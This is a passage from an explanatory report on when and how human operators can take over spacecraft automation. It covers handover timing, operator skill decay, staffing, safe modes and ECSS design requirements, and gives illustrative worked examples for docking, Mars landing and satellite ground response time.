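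This experiment isn't strong evidence against the out-of-the-loop problem. The pilots knew which two failures to expect, and each descent lasted no more than 95 seconds, which left little time for boredom. Even the "rare" failures happened in a quarter of the descents, whereas a real crew may monitor a system for hundreds of hours without a failure. The effect of failure frequency is more useful to planners, since it suggests that people who have recently seen failures are better at finding the next one.

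### Switching to manual above a simulated Moon

The experiments closest to a real handover come from a group at MIT. Hainley (2011), in *Lunar landing*, had 13 people with flight simulator experience fly 24 approaches each. Every approach began on autopilot and then switched to one of three manual modes:

- the pilot controlled pitch, and the computer controlled the rate of descent,
- the pilot controlled pitch, roll and yaw, and the computer still controlled the descent,
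- the pilot controlled all three rotations and also adjusted the rate of descent in steps.

In half of the approaches, the landing point changed at the moment of the switch, much as it did for Armstrong. The participants also had to call out their altitude, fuel and location, and respond to a small side task that measured how much attention they had left.

All 13 rated their workload lowest before the switch and highest during it. Their responses to the side task slowed after the switch, and their callouts became less accurate. The journal version, *Pilot Performance, Workload, and Situation Awareness During Lunar Landing Mode Transitions* (2013), reports that these losses grew in proportion to the number of axes the pilot controlled by hand. The simulated lander was heavy and responded sluggishly, which made manual control harder.

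A plausible explanation is that the switch adds the work of flying before the pilot has dropped any of the monitoring. Johnson, Duda and colleagues (2017), who modelled the same kind of landing, write that the total demand may exceed the pilot's available attention. Participants in these experiments knew that every approach would include a switch. An unexpected one would presumably be harder, so the results are probably a lower limit on the difficulty.

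Kaderka's other experiment, with 14 experienced pilots, added failures to the landing: a thruster stuck on, a noisy guidance display or a fuel leak. Pilots had more trouble keeping track of the situation when they controlled more axes, and more still when they also had to look for failures. How quickly they detected a failure depended on its type and on how many axes they were controlling. Simulator motion made no difference, even for failures that a pilot could feel. Watching an instrument more closely to fly by it did not make pilots quicker to spot a failure that showed up on it.

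These findings make partial takeovers like Armstrong's on Apollo 11 attractive. A person who chooses the landing site doesn't necessarily have to fly every axis.

### Docking skill, practice and sleep

Russian cosmonauts have trained manual docking on a simulator in orbit since the 1990s, as part of an experiment named PILOT. Johannes and colleagues report results from 32 cosmonauts on Mir and the International Space Station. They combined docking performance with physical effort, which they derived from heart rate and other body signals:

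reliability = performance × (1 − effort)

Both quantities run from 0 to 1, so a cosmonaut who scores 0.9 for performance with an effort of 0.4 gets a reliability of 0.54. A cosmonaut who performs equally well with less effort scores higher, on the theory that someone already working hard has less in reserve. Average reliability rose from 0.45 on Mir to 0.51 and 0.50 in the two periods on the International Space Station, and it didn't decline during missions. These scores are useful for comparing training sessions, but they are not probabilities of a successful docking.

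Johannes (2016), in *Performance Assessment in the PILOT Experiment*, gives the average accuracy on docking tasks as 0.63 for 5 cosmonauts on Mir and 0.88 for 12 on the International Space Station (ISS). For the final approach alone, the averages were similar, at 0.81 and 0.84. Practice probably explains part of the rise. Cosmonauts on Mir did the experiment sporadically, with three docking tasks per session, while those on the ISS did five tasks every month. The stations also differed in their simulator graphics and in the training cosmonauts received outside the experiment, so the improvement cannot be attributed to monthly practice alone.

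The same research programme found that manual docking skill deteriorates within about three months without practice, which is the most useful figure for training plans. This estimate is based on early findings from a small number of people and could easily be off by a month or more for a particular cosmonaut. Tsibliyev had last trained in a simulator four months before the M-34 collision, so by this estimate he was already overdue for practice.

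Tiredness seems to impair docking only slightly, at least on simple tasks. Piechowski, Kalkoffen and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of total sleep deprivation on performance*, taught 62 beginners to dock a simulated spacecraft and tested each of them once after a normal night and once after about 24 hours awake. Average accuracy fell from 0.78 to 0.74, and the loss appeared only at the harder levels. In a separate ten-minute reaction test, the number of responses slower than half a second rose from 1.8 to 9.4 per test.

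The beginners also improved from 0.73 in their first session to 0.79 in their second, so one extra session of practice helped slightly more than a night's sleep. Professionals would probably gain less from an extra session because they have less left to learn. Piechowski and colleagues suggest that the volunteers may also have fought off sleepiness because the task was new and fun. They cite two smaller studies, one on docking and one on docking and grappling (catching an object with a robotic arm), in which sleep loss did not reduce performance. A controller in the sixth hour of a quiet night shift would not have the novelty of the task to help them stay awake.

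Moore, Dilda and colleagues (2019), in *Long-duration spaceflight adversely affects post-landing operator proficiency*, count five significant incidents with remotely operated equipment. In one, the space station's robotic arm hit a payload door of the space shuttle, and in another it came within 1.5 metres of the shuttle's own arm. The operators were trained and working with planned procedures, so the incidents suggest that operators need spare distance as well as spare time.

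### After months in orbit

An operator on board may also be in poor physical shape when they have to take over a landing. Moore and colleagues tested eight astronauts before and after stays of about 171 days on the space station. Most took the second test 20 to 22 hours after touchdown. They drove a simulated car along a winding mountain road and had to stay in the right-hand lane. After the flight, they spent 25.6 percent of the time in the wrong lane, up from 8.6 percent before it, and took 2.4 seconds instead of 1.4 to get back after each mistake. By the fourth day they had recovered.

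Their reaction times had not changed, at about 0.29 seconds, so they would have passed a fitness-to-drive test that measured only reaction time. They could also follow a moving target with a computer mouse as well as before, but when they had to type in codes at the same time, their tracking error roughly doubled.

Two comparison groups help rule out other explanations. Twelve people who stayed on Earth did not get significantly worse when they repeated the test after an equally long break, and neither did nine people after 30 hours without sleep. However, the Earth group had spent 22 percent of the time in the wrong lane even before the break. The astronauts therefore lost an advantage over ordinary drivers rather than becoming far worse than them, though the astronauts were also driving more slowly. On landing day, astronauts handled a slalom between cones as well as before. Moore and colleagues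 tentatively attribute this to a weaker sense of slow tilts, which occur in a long bend, whereas the tilts in a slalom are quick.

A crew that lands on Mars could need these abilities during the landing itself, without the 20 hours of recovery that most of the astronauts had before the test. Shuttle pilots had to fly right after shorter stays in weightlessness, and Moore and colleagues report that the touchdown was outside acceptable limits in 20 percent of the first 100 missions. Short flights may be easier on the body than long ones. *Effects of short-duration spaceflight on the execution of critical mission tasks* reports that 36 astronauts needed 4.24 seconds to stand up steadily after long missions, compared with 1.89 before, while 10 astronauts on short missions showed no significant change. That is mildly encouraging for trips to the Moon, although standing up is a very different task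 from landing a spacecraft.

*Supervisory Control with Dual Tasking in Post G-Transition Vehicle Landings* describes a more direct test that McDonnell, Weiss and colleagues have designed for NASA. Astronauts who have just gone through a change in gravity will supervise an automated landing while doing a second task, with the option to divert the lander or override the automation.

### One controller, many satellites

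Ground controllers are well rested and feel normal gravity, but they may have to divide their attention between many spacecraft. In *Robot, Take the Joystick*, Smith, Mott and Williams interviewed five people who work in space robotics. One said that without automation a large fleet would need "thousands of people coordinating with each other". The interviewees expected people to set the goals and step in when an alert required it. Five interviews can't establish how the industry works, but the role they describe closely matches the conditions in which the out-of-the-loop problem arises.

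A simple queue shows how the size of the fleet affects the wait. Suppose that each satellite raises an alert once every 20 days, at random, that an alert takes one controller half an hour to resolve, and that a controller is always on duty. If ρ is the share of time that the controller is busy and s is the time per alert, the average wait before the controller can start on a new alert is

ρ × s / (2 × (1 − ρ))

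With 100 satellites, there are five alerts a day, the controller is busy about 10 percent of the time, and a new alert waits less than 2 minutes on average. With 400 satellites, the controller is busy 42 percent of the time, and the average wait is about 11 minutes, which is about six times as long.

Assuming that alerts come at random is dangerous, because a solar storm or a faulty software update can affect many satellites at once. If ten of them raise an alert together, the last one waits four and a half hours. Operators of large fleets therefore need satellites that can hold a safe mode for at least that long, or extra people they can call in.

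### Planning for the slow operator

Mission planners should set the time allowed for a takeover at a slow percentile of measured runs. Allowing the 95th-percentile time would still leave one takeover in 20 too slow, so a function whose loss could kill people needs a higher percentile. For the older group of drivers who were reading in the example above, the 95th percentile is 7.8 seconds and the 99th is about 10.3 seconds. Estimating a percentile this high from rehearsals takes many more runs than estimating an average, and the result depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution.

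The runs should also resemble the real event, with unannounced faults, operators who have been monitoring for hours, and timing that starts when the fault occurs. A run should count as successful only if the operator regains control safely, no matter how fast the response. Planners can then add the waiting time for signals and contact windows to the measured takeover times to get the total time required.

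### Shifts, on-call teams and the right to command

Staffing one control room seat around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Holidays, illness, training and the overlap between shifts raise that to five or six. Shifts should overlap because a controller who has just arrived needs a briefing on what each spacecraft has been doing.

On-call engineers are cheaper, but they have to wake up, log in and read the data before they can start on the problem. This delay can matter a great deal for a satellite like InnoCube, which a ground station can see for at most 12 minutes per pass. If a fault appears at the start of a pass, an engineer who can send a command within 10 minutes can fix it during that pass, but one who needs 20 minutes has to wait for the next pass, which begins at least 95 minutes after the first. On-call teams therefore suit satellites that can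 operate safely without help for hours or days, while critical phases need someone at the console. Managers should also test their on-call teams at night without warning, because daytime tests don't show how quickly the teams respond at night.

Teams lose further time if nobody knows who may give the order. For each phase of a flight, planners can name one person with authority to take control, a deputy, and the conditions under which either may act without asking. On Apollo 11, the answer about the 1202 alarm passed through four people and arrived in time partly because each knew whose job it was to decide. Planners should also specify who can stop an operation. On Mir, the pay scheme gave the crew a reason to carry on with the M-34 docking. Letting any crew member call an abort without losing money would have removed that reason.

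Giving everyone an abort button also creates risk. An interviewee in Smith and colleagues' study described a company that let people abort an operation to increase trust in its system, although an abort "at the wrong time could actually put the whole scenario at higher risk". Another feared operators "grabbing the stick and going haywire". Planners should work out in advance when an abort is safe and when it makes things worse, and operators should rehearse both cases. Someone also has to decide when the operator has better information than the machine, because the operator's authority is most useful then.

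When there are two operators, one can fly while the other talks and reads instruments, as Wilmore and Williams did on Starliner. The astronauts' trouble doing two tasks at once after landing is a good reason to make this a rule. Moore and colleagues also recommend considering people's limits in doing two tasks at once when a crew divides up its work for critical phases.

### Refresher training

*Training for Long-Duration Space Missions*, a NASA literature review, distinguishes initial training, refresher training and just-in-time training, which is given shortly before someone needs the skill. The main problem it identifies is that researchers lack a structured way to measure how skills decay. Until they have one, the docking studies are the best guide. Johannes and colleagues recommend at least five training flights a month, concentrating on the final approach and contact. The beginners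 in the sleep study took a little over four minutes per docking, so five flights would take roughly 20 minutes a month, which is little time for a crew on a half-year mission.

Keeping operators motivated is harder than scheduling their training. Johannes and colleagues note that cosmonauts are practising a skill they may never use, and compare the repetition to practising the piano. Feedback on progress may help, as may adding realistic faults to the exercises. Marquez and Ramirez suggest testing operators with both frequent and rare failures, because frequent ones teach people what a failure looks like and rare ones show whether they still notice it. They also cite earlier work that recommends letting operators take over from the automation occasionally and inserting artificial failures during uncritical periods. Both practices transfer easily to satellite control rooms, provided that real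 alerts always take precedence over exercises.

Just-in-time training is a useful addition for landings at the end of a long journey, and Moore and colleagues recommend practising on a realistic simulator during the flight. They also want astronauts to test their own fitness before a demanding manual task. The test should include doing two tasks at once, because a simple reaction-time test would have missed the problem.

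Training cannot cover every fault. After an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13, the crew steered home with the lunar module's engine, a manoeuvre they had never trained for, but they had days to work and the support of mission control. A crew with only minutes can use only what it has already practised, so training time should go first to the faults that leave the least time to get advice.

### Displays that keep operators in the loop

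If pilots detect a fault by comparing an instrument with their expectations, a display can help by showing the expected value next to the measured one. It can't make up for a missing sensor, though, and M-34's operator had no measurements of speed or distance to compare.

Louder or more varied alarms help much less. In one driving experiment reviewed by Liang and colleagues, people watching a video took over after 2.42 seconds with only a visual warning, and after 1.95 seconds when sound and vibration were added. Half a second may save a driver, but it is negligible in a docking that lasts several minutes. Stronger alarms matter more when an operator would otherwise miss the warning altogether, for example because they are looking at another satellite.

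Operators also need to see why the automation is doing what it does. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype interface that the US Air Force Research Laboratory built for supervising satellites under neural-network control. A safety program checks each action the network proposes and changes it if it would break a limit. The operator sees both the proposed action and the one the satellite carried out. Frequent differences between the two hint that the network is performing poorly, possibly well before anything goes wrong.

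The operator can respond in stages by adjusting the safety limits, choosing another network that engineers trained before the mission, or sending scripted commands that override the network. These options let a controller intervene without taking over completely, which should help keep them involved. Hobbs and colleagues drew on research about trust in automation and on feedback from members of the US Space Force, but they leave studies of how well operators perform with the interface to future work. Until somebody tests it with controllers who have sat through a long, uneventful shift, planners can't assume that a better display reduces the time controllers need to take over.

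## Working out whether control can be handed over in time

A planner can check a proposed handover on paper by comparing the available time with the required time. The available time depends mostly on the fault and on how the spacecraft is moving. The required time depends on the operators, their equipment and their distance from the spacecraft. A handover is feasible if the available time exceeds the required time by at least a margin the planner set beforehand.

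Planners have to make this comparison for each fault in each phase of flight. The work is manageable because many faults have the same effect. A stuck valve, debris in a fuel line and a dead power supply can all leave a spacecraft turning too slowly, and the operator may have about the same time to respond in each case. Johnson, Ghoshal and colleagues describe in *Fault Management Metrics* how engineers on NASA's Space Launch System rocket grouped more than 16,000 ways a part could fail into about 1,300 scenarios that could end the mission, and then into just over 100 cases to analyse.

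### Adding up the required time

The required time has nine terms:

required time = detection + alert + wait for contact + signal down + understanding + decision + command preparation + signal up + effect

and the handover is feasible if

available time ≥ required time + margin

The available time starts when the fault occurs, before anyone knows about it, so detection time has to be counted from then too.

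| Term | What it covers | How a planner can estimate it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | From the start of the fault until software or a person picks it up | Put the fault into a simulator and take the slowest result |
| Alert | From detection until an operator notices the alarm | Time the whole chain, including phone calls at night |
| Wait for contact | Until the next contact window opens | Take the longest gap in the schedule |
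| Signal down | Radio travel time, relays and processing on the ground | Divide distance by the speed of light and add measured processing time |
| Understanding | Until the operator knows what is happening | Take a slow percentile from unannounced rehearsals |
| Decision | Choosing a response and getting approval | Rehearse with the people who really give the approval |
| Command preparation | Writing and checking a command, or switching to manual control | Time it in the same rehearsals |
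| Signal up | The trip back to the spacecraft | As for the signal down, plus a second wait if the window has closed |
| Effect | From the command's arrival until the action begins to work | Test the hardware and software |

The steps don't always happen in this order. A controller on Earth, for example, gets the alert only after the signal has come down. The order doesn't affect the total time, but overlapping steps shorten it. A planner should subtract an overlap only if rehearsals show that it happens.

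Detection time is easy to underestimate. NASA's *Fault Management Handbook* (2012), an unapproved draft, divides it into the time before a fault has a visible effect and the time before a monitor picks up that effect. The ECSS standard does not allow fault monitoring to react to a single reading, presumably to prevent one bad reading from setting off a false alarm. If a sensor reports a temperature every 8 seconds and the software waits for three readings above the limit, detection can take up to 24 seconds after the temperature crosses the limit. A tighter limit catches the fault sooner, but Johnson and colleagues point out that it also produces more false alarms. Each one triggers an unnecessary response, which can lose data, use up spare equipment or end the mission.

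For controllers on Earth, waiting for contact is often the longest part of a handover. A single ground station sees a low satellite like InnoCube for at most about an eighth of each orbit, so if faults occur at random, at least about seven in eight start while the satellite is out of view. Planners may also have to count the wait twice, because a team that needs an hour to find an answer will miss the rest of the pass in which it learned of the fault and have to wait for another.

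The time an operator needs to understand a failure depends on how many causes are plausible. Johnson and colleagues describe a failure that any of three components is equally likely to have caused. An operator who can check only one has a one-in-three chance of finding the cause, so the planner should allow time to check all three, which is six minutes if each check takes two. Software can shorten this step without taking over the decision. At Level 2 of the scale in *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2025), the spacecraft forecasts risks and works out countermeasures, but the ground still has to start them.

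Some of the time spent preparing commands is for safety. ECSS forbids any single command that could cause the loss of the mission if it runs at the wrong moment, and suggests using two commands for critical functions, one to arm and one to fire. After a communication gap, controllers also need to find out what the spacecraft did. Eurasia Review recommends that before new instructions with serious consequences take effect, both sides establish which commands the spacecraft carried out, which permissions have expired and how the spacecraft is now configured.

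The margin has to cover errors in both durations. The simplest method is to add a fixed share of the required time. The examples below use half, as an illustrative figure. A more careful method, which Johnson and colleagues use to judge a response, is to estimate the probability that the whole response finishes before the harm occurs. For that, the planner needs to know how much each term varies and whether the terms vary together. A confusing fault slows down understanding, decision and command preparation together, so the total can easily vary more than it would if the terms were independent and a fast step could partly offset a slow one.

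### A docking with 75 seconds to act

All the numbers in this example are illustrative. A cargo ship is 100 metres from a space station and approaching at 1 metre per second when its guidance fails, so it won't brake by itself. It will hit the station in 100 seconds. Its thrusters can slow it by 0.02 metres per second every second, so stopping takes

1 / 0.02 = 50 seconds

and

1² / (2 × 0.02) = 25 metres

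The ship must therefore start braking when it is still 25 metres away. It covers the 75 metres before that point in 75 seconds, which is the available time. This already excludes the 50 seconds of braking, so adding them to the required time would count them twice. The "effect" term ends when the thrusters start firing.

A crew member inside the station has remote controls and a good view of the ship. The understanding time below is the 20-second estimate for fast-jet pilots from the previous section, and the other times are guesses.

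| Step | Time (s) |
| --- | --- |
| Detection | 5 |
| Alert | 1 |
| Wait for contact | 0 |
| Signal down | 0 |
| Understanding | 20 |
| Decision | 10 |
| Command preparation (switching to manual control) | 5 |
| Signal up | 0 |
| Effect | 2 |
| **Required time** | **43** |

This leaves 32 seconds. A margin of half the required time is 21.5 seconds, so the handover passes the test with 10.5 seconds to spare.

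It doesn't take much to change the result. If the crew member takes twice as long to understand and decide, the required time rises to 73 seconds. The ship still stops, but with only 2 seconds to spare, and the handover fails the test. A different fault can be worse still. Suppose a thruster has stuck open and is pushing the ship towards the station at 0.01 metres per second every second, until the crew member shuts it off and starts braking. After t seconds the ship has covered t + 0.005t² metres and is moving at 1 + 0.01t metres per second, so the last moment to act satisfies

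100 − t − 0.005t² = (1 + 0.01t)² / (2 × 0.02)

which gives t ≈ 41 seconds. A thruster with half the strength of the brakes has cut the available time from 75 seconds to 41, and even the normal takeover of 43 seconds comes too late. This is why planners can't use one figure for a whole phase of flight.

If the operators can't be faster, planners can slow down the approach. For a distance d, braking a, and a required time including margin of T, the highest speed that still leaves room for a handover is

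v = a × (√(T² + 2d/a) − T)

With T = 64.5 seconds and the same brakes, this gives:

| Distance from the station (m) | Highest approach speed (m/s) |
| --- | --- |
| 250 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 1.1 |
| 30 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.15 |

Three of these distances come from a real approach, described in Spaceflight Now's *Dragon rendezvous profile*. SpaceX's cargo capsule has hold points 250, 30 and 10 metres from the International Space Station, and the station's robotic arm catches it at the last one. At a hold point the capsule stops getting closer, which gives people time to assess the situation. At 250 metres the astronauts also test that they can command the capsule to hold or abort, so they know the last steps of a takeover work before they depend on them.

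The speeds in the table are upper limits for a failure of guidance alone. To cover the stuck thruster as well, the ship would have to go slower or the crew would need a quicker way to respond, such as a single button that makes the ship back away.

### Twelve minutes from Earth

If a spacecraft takes about seven minutes to descend to the surface of Mars and a signal takes 12 minutes to reach Earth, the spacecraft will have landed or crashed about five minutes before controllers receive the first sign that it has entered the atmosphere. A signal takes 24 minutes to travel both ways, so even if controllers understood a fault and sent a command instantly, the command would arrive about 17 minutes after the descent had ended.

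A better launch date doesn't solve the problem. Even at the short end of Eurasia Review's range, with Mars about 4 light-minutes away, a signal's round trip takes 8 minutes. In rare years Mars comes slightly closer, which cuts the round trip to just over 6 minutes. That leaves less than a minute for everything else, and only if the fault occurs at the very start of the descent.

A rover at the same distance can stop. Suppose that its wheels start to slip and it halts by itself within seconds. The steps on Earth might then look like this, again with illustrative numbers:

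| Step | Time (h) |
| --- | --- |
| Detection and alert | under 0.1 |
| Wait for a relay satellite | 4 |
| Signal down | 0.2 |
| Understanding | 3 |
| Decision | 1 |
| Command preparation, including a rehearsal in simulation | 2 |
| Wait for the next relay satellite | 8 |
| Signal up | 0.2 |
| Effect | 0.1 |
| **Required time** | **about 18.5** |

Controllers need about 28 hours, including the margin. If the parked rover has enough power to survive for 20 days, they have 480 hours, so they can wait overnight before deciding, ask a specialist and test their solution on a copy of the rover.

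The rover has this time only because it stopped without waiting for a command. A rover driving at 4 centimetres per second would cover about 58 metres in the 24 minutes the signals take, far enough to reach a hazard nobody had seen. NASA recommends automatic fault handling whenever a fault becomes critical in less time than signals take to travel or a gap in contact lasts.

*A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026) proposes a shortcut, an "Autonomy Necessity Score" that depends only on the round-trip signal time τ in seconds. The published scores fit the formula

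score = log₁₀(1 + τ) / 5

The score is a quick way to rank missions by how much signal delay limits their controllers. A spacecraft in low Earth orbit scores about 0.06, a Mars landing with an 840-second signal round trip scores 0.585, and a spacecraft near Saturn scores 0.796. However, the score leaves out the available time. In this example, the landing craft and the parked rover both score 0.63, although controllers can't help the landing craft and have weeks to help the rover. The cargo ship near the station would score close to zero, which suggests that Earth could make every decision, even though a crew member on the spot barely has enough time.

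### The planner's four choices

The examples differ in how much time there is, whether the machine can reach a safe state, and whether people can undo its actions later. These three properties lead to four ways of dividing control.

| Choice | When it fits |
| --- | --- |
| Hand over | The available time exceeds the required time plus the margin. |
| Hold in a safe state first | A direct handover would take too long, but the machine can reach a safe state within the available time and stay there until people have acted. |
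| Act within limits set in advance | The machine can't reach a safe state, or waiting would cost too much. People can correct the results later, or have limited in advance how bad they can get. |
| Leave the machine in control | There is no time and no safe state, and nobody can undo the action. |

Handing over control lets people deal with situations that the designers didn't foresee, as Armstrong did when the computer was taking Apollo 11 into a boulder field. In NASA's experience, most in-flight failures occur in unexpected places, which strengthens the case for a handover whenever there is time. But people can also interrupt a spacecraft that is doing fine, and NASA warns that a crew with too little information may call off a rendezvous because of a harmless fault they don't understand. Having enough time for a handover also doesn't mean that the operator will do better than the machine.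 Progress M-34 hit Mir after an approach that lasted about a quarter of an hour.

Putting the spacecraft in a safe state first splits the response into two parts with separate deadlines. The automatic systems must contain the fault before it does lasting damage, and operators must then restore normal operation before the mission loses something it can't get back. The harm from waiting depends on the mission. A satellite that surveys the Earth several times over can make up a lost day, but a probe flying past a comet collects all its data in one short encounter and may lose all of it by going into safe mode.

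False alarms are the other main drawback, because under ECSS rules controllers normally can't interrupt a transition to safe mode once it has started. ECSS therefore reserves safe mode for faults that affect a critical function of the whole spacecraft. Near a station, the equivalent of safe mode is backing away to a safe hold point, which NASA recommends when a fault means the spacecraft no longer meets the rules for continuing but there is no immediate risk of collision.

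People can set limits in advance within which a spacecraft may act on its own. Eurasia Review suggests that a mission should specify where the spacecraft may go, which actions it may take, which reserves it must not touch and which decisions need new approval. A rover that loses track of its position could then use approved checks to find it again and continue along its approved route. It would not be allowed to drive into unassessed terrain or use up its emergency power, because its controllers might be unable to undo the consequences. Similarly, spacecraft at Level 3 of *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* carry out their own plans for dealing with faults without approval, but submit plans for the mission as a whole to the ground.

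People have to predict what the limits should be, and they can get them wrong. A spacecraft can obey all its rules and still be damaged because the rules didn't suit that flight. Narrow limits can also make a rover miss a rare geological event that will be over before the next instruction arrives. Planners can reduce both problems by starting with actions that are easy to reverse, then widening the limits after they have seen how the spacecraft uses them.

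One option is to leave the machine in control. NASA considers the time to respond to a propulsion, navigation or control fault during powered ascent generally too short even for a crew on board. During a landing, faults can become critical in seconds or milliseconds, and a late human command based on old information could easily make things worse. But if the machine keeps control, nobody can step in when something happens that the designers didn't anticipate. The spacecraft's safety then depends on testing and on spare equipment that takes over quickly. Even detecting a fault can be hard, because uncertainty about the atmosphere can hide a propulsion failure during entry.

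The last useful human decision in such a phase often comes just before it begins, so planners should schedule a check then, while they can still wait. They can also consider whether the phase could allow more time to recover from a problem. A spacecraft that enters a very low, unstable orbit has to raise it at the first attempt or soon after, but one with repeated opportunities over hours or days can wait for controllers to work out a new plan. NASA notes that designers can adjust a mission to suit the preferred response if they start the analysis early.

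One flight can call for all four choices. The times in the table below come from NASA's draft handbook, and the last column shows the result of applying the four tests to them.

| Phase | Time before a fault becomes critical | Likely choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Powered ascent | Very short | Leave the machine in control, including automatic aborts |
| Coasting in orbit or between planets | Very long for most faults | Hold in safe mode first |
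| Rendezvous at long range | Generally long | Hand over to the ground |
| Close to another spacecraft | Minutes | Hand over to a crew, or back away to a hold point |
| Final docking | Seconds | Act within limits, such as an automatic retreat |
| Entry, descent and landing | Seconds to milliseconds | Leave the machine in control |
| Rover driving on a planet | Depends on the terrain | Stop first, then hand over |

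The last column is only a starting point, because functions within the same phase can have very different deadlines. An engine failure close to the Moon may leave a crew no time to respond, but Armstrong had three minutes to choose a landing site. A planner could sensibly leave engine faults to the machine and the choice of site to the pilot. For crewed launches, NASA similarly recommends automatic aborts wherever time is critical, while always letting the crew start or override one.

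### Setting the ground response time

For uncrewed spacecraft, ECSS turns these comparisons into a design requirement through the ground response time, which has one value for ordinary phases and another for critical phases. No situation, normal or not, may require the ground to react sooner than the value for the current phase. After separating from its launcher, the spacecraft must also be able to survive without help for the length of the critical-phase value.

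The spacecraft's designers have to work within these figures. If the ground response time is 24 hours, they have to make sure that every fault they anticipate either leaves controllers at least 24 hours to act or gets a response on board. Controllers can handle faults that take longer to develop than the ground response time, and the spacecraft needs one of the other three choices for the rest.

ECSS expresses both times in hours but doesn't prescribe values, because they depend on the mission. It lists three things that the design of on-board autonomy should take into account: the longest acceptable interruption to the mission, the expected ground station coverage, and how long the ground might be unexpectedly unavailable. A planner can combine the last two with the required time. The following illustrative numbers are for a satellite in low Earth orbit.

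| Term | Ordinary phase (h) | First days after launch (h) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Longest wait for a pass | 10 | 1 |
| Alert | 1 | 0 |
| Understanding and decision | 3 | 0.5 |
| Command preparation | 2 | 0.5 |
| Longest wait for the next pass | 10 | 1 |
| **Required time** | **26** | **3** |
| Margin of one half | 13 | 1.5 |
| Unexpected loss of a ground station | 24 | 1 |
| **Total** | **63** | **5.5** |
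| **Ground response time, rounded up** | **72** | **6** |

The satellite can request help sooner in the more dangerous phase because the planner has paid for more ground stations and a full team at the consoles for those days. The shorter figure is valid only while they are there, so a planner who writes "6 hours" into the design also commits the operating company to that staffing. In the ordinary phase, a team that works nine to five on weekdays can't use the one-hour alert time in the table, because an alarm that comes in at five o'clock on Friday would wait 64 hours for somebody to see it.

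The planner then compares the ground response time with the time each fault allows. Suppose the solar panels fail to open after launch and the battery lasts four hours. The ground response time is six hours, so the design doesn't comply. The planner can add ground stations to shorten the gaps, fit a larger battery, or program the satellite to retry opening the panels by itself. The last option is probably the cheapest, and it is a small example of acting within limits set in advance. The same comparison applies to a predicted close approach with another satellite, with the warning time in place of the battery life.

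A long ground response time allows a small team, fewer night shifts and fewer rented stations, and it gives controllers time to think. But on-board software must then handle more faults, and that software costs money to develop and test and can raise false alarms. ECSS notes more generally that making a spacecraft easier to operate can increase development costs but reduces operating costs. For a single satellite with a short life, paying people to watch it may be cheaper than developing the software, but a large fleet of identical satellites can share software that is developed once.

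Some other ECSS figures help a planner check the estimate. Each mission sets a maximum time between entering safe mode and starting to transmit, which adds to the alert term. It also sets a time within which controllers must be able to return the spacecraft to normal operation, even at the lowest data rate available in safe mode. Another setting covers problems on the ground. If no command arrives for a set period, the spacecraft starts a recovery procedure by itself, for example by switching to a spare radio. That period has to be longer than the normal gaps between commands, such as weekends, or the spacecraft will start the procedure when nothing is wrong.

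The ground response time can also become outdated in flight. A satellite that could survive for 80 hours after a power fault meets a 72-hour requirement, but if it loses one of two identical batteries it may last only 40. The controllers still need up to 63 hours, so the handover that worked at launch no longer does. Software that predicts when a component will fail can give some warning, and Johnson and colleagues treat such a prediction as an estimate of the available time. If the prediction is too optimistic, the component fails before anybody has acted, and if it is too cautious, the operators replace or switch off working equipment.

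## Designing a spacecraft that can be taken over

A handover planned to fit the available time can still fail if the spacecraft doesn't report what went wrong, or if its software undoes the operator's commands. For uncrewed spacecraft, *Space segment operability*, the European standard that the ground response time comes from, contains requirements that address both problems. ECSS issued the current revision in October 2025, replacing a 2008 version. Each mission tailors the standard by selecting the requirements it needs and adding its own, so a satellite that follows it may lack some of the provisions described here.

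### Passing a failure up to the ground

ECSS requires a spacecraft to deal with a failure at the lowest level that can handle it. If a temperature sensor stops responding, for example, the software first repeats its request and then switches to a spare sensor. If that fails too, software for the whole spacecraft may restart the computer or enter safe mode. Ground controllers are the highest level and have to handle only the failures that no level on board can. A minor fault, such as one lost message, therefore doesn't interrupt the mission or require calling controllers at night.

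To avoid an endless loop, the software must not keep switching between a main unit and its spare, and a subsystem must not return automatically to a unit that may have failed. The software that detects failures must also be independent of the function it checks, for example by using different sensors, because one broken sensor could otherwise give both false readings. The extra sensors add cost and mass.

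The larger drawback is delay, since each level takes time before the next one starts. If the retries took 30 seconds, the switch to a spare unit 2 minutes and the restart 10 minutes, ground controllers would learn after 12.5 minutes at the earliest that they had to act. Planners have to include this delay in the detection time. It hardly matters for a satellite with four hours of battery, but the cargo ship in the docking example had only 75 seconds. Designers should have a spacecraft near a station alert the crew at the first failed retry while the automatic repairs continue.

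### Waiting with the link open

If the repairs fail, safe mode must bring the spacecraft into a stable state from any starting condition, without relying on values left over from before the fault. To keep the link open, ECSS requires at least two receivers with different antennas to stay on throughout the mission. Basic commands, such as restarting the computer or switching on a transmitter, must also reach the hardware without going through the on-board software.

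These provisions keep a spacecraft reachable after it survives a fault, but they cover only the spacecraft's end of the link. A second receiver would not have helped the controllers of Nauka, because the International Space Station wasn't passing over Russian ground stations. Antennas that work in any orientation also tend to have low data rates, so controllers may have to diagnose the fault from very little data.

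Only the ground can end safe mode, so the spacecraft can't resume the activity that caused the fault until controllers have investigated it. The mission stops until they have time to do so. To shorten the interruption, once controllers start the return to normal operation, the spacecraft must complete it by itself. It must also be able to go straight from safe mode to a mode for orbit manoeuvres, in case an urgent burn is due. Controllers can disable automatic entry into safe mode as a last resort, but no routine operation may depend on that.

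On a crewed spacecraft, the crew can do part of this work. NASA's *HR-39*, a page in the agency's software handbook, still calls for critical systems that can put themselves in a safe state when there is no contact with Earth and the crew is incapacitated.

### When the ground goes silent

ECSS requires a spacecraft to start a recovery when no command arrives for a set time. The recovery may reconfigure the radio equipment or reset the whole spacecraft. It also covers some human errors, such as a command that selects the wrong antenna.

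If the timer runs for 72 hours and the receiver fails an hour after the last command, the satellite does not respond to the failure for 71 hours. A shorter timer would restore the link sooner but would also go off more often when nothing is wrong. Controllers can change the timer in flight, so they can shorten it before a critical phase, when they will be sending commands often anyway.

A spacecraft that accepts only authenticated commands will reject every command if its keys no longer match those on the ground, and ECSS notes that the recovery may have to clear the authentication. This could give an attacker a reason to jam the link until the timer runs out, so designers should make the spacecraft accept as few commands as possible in this state.

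### Reports that explain an action

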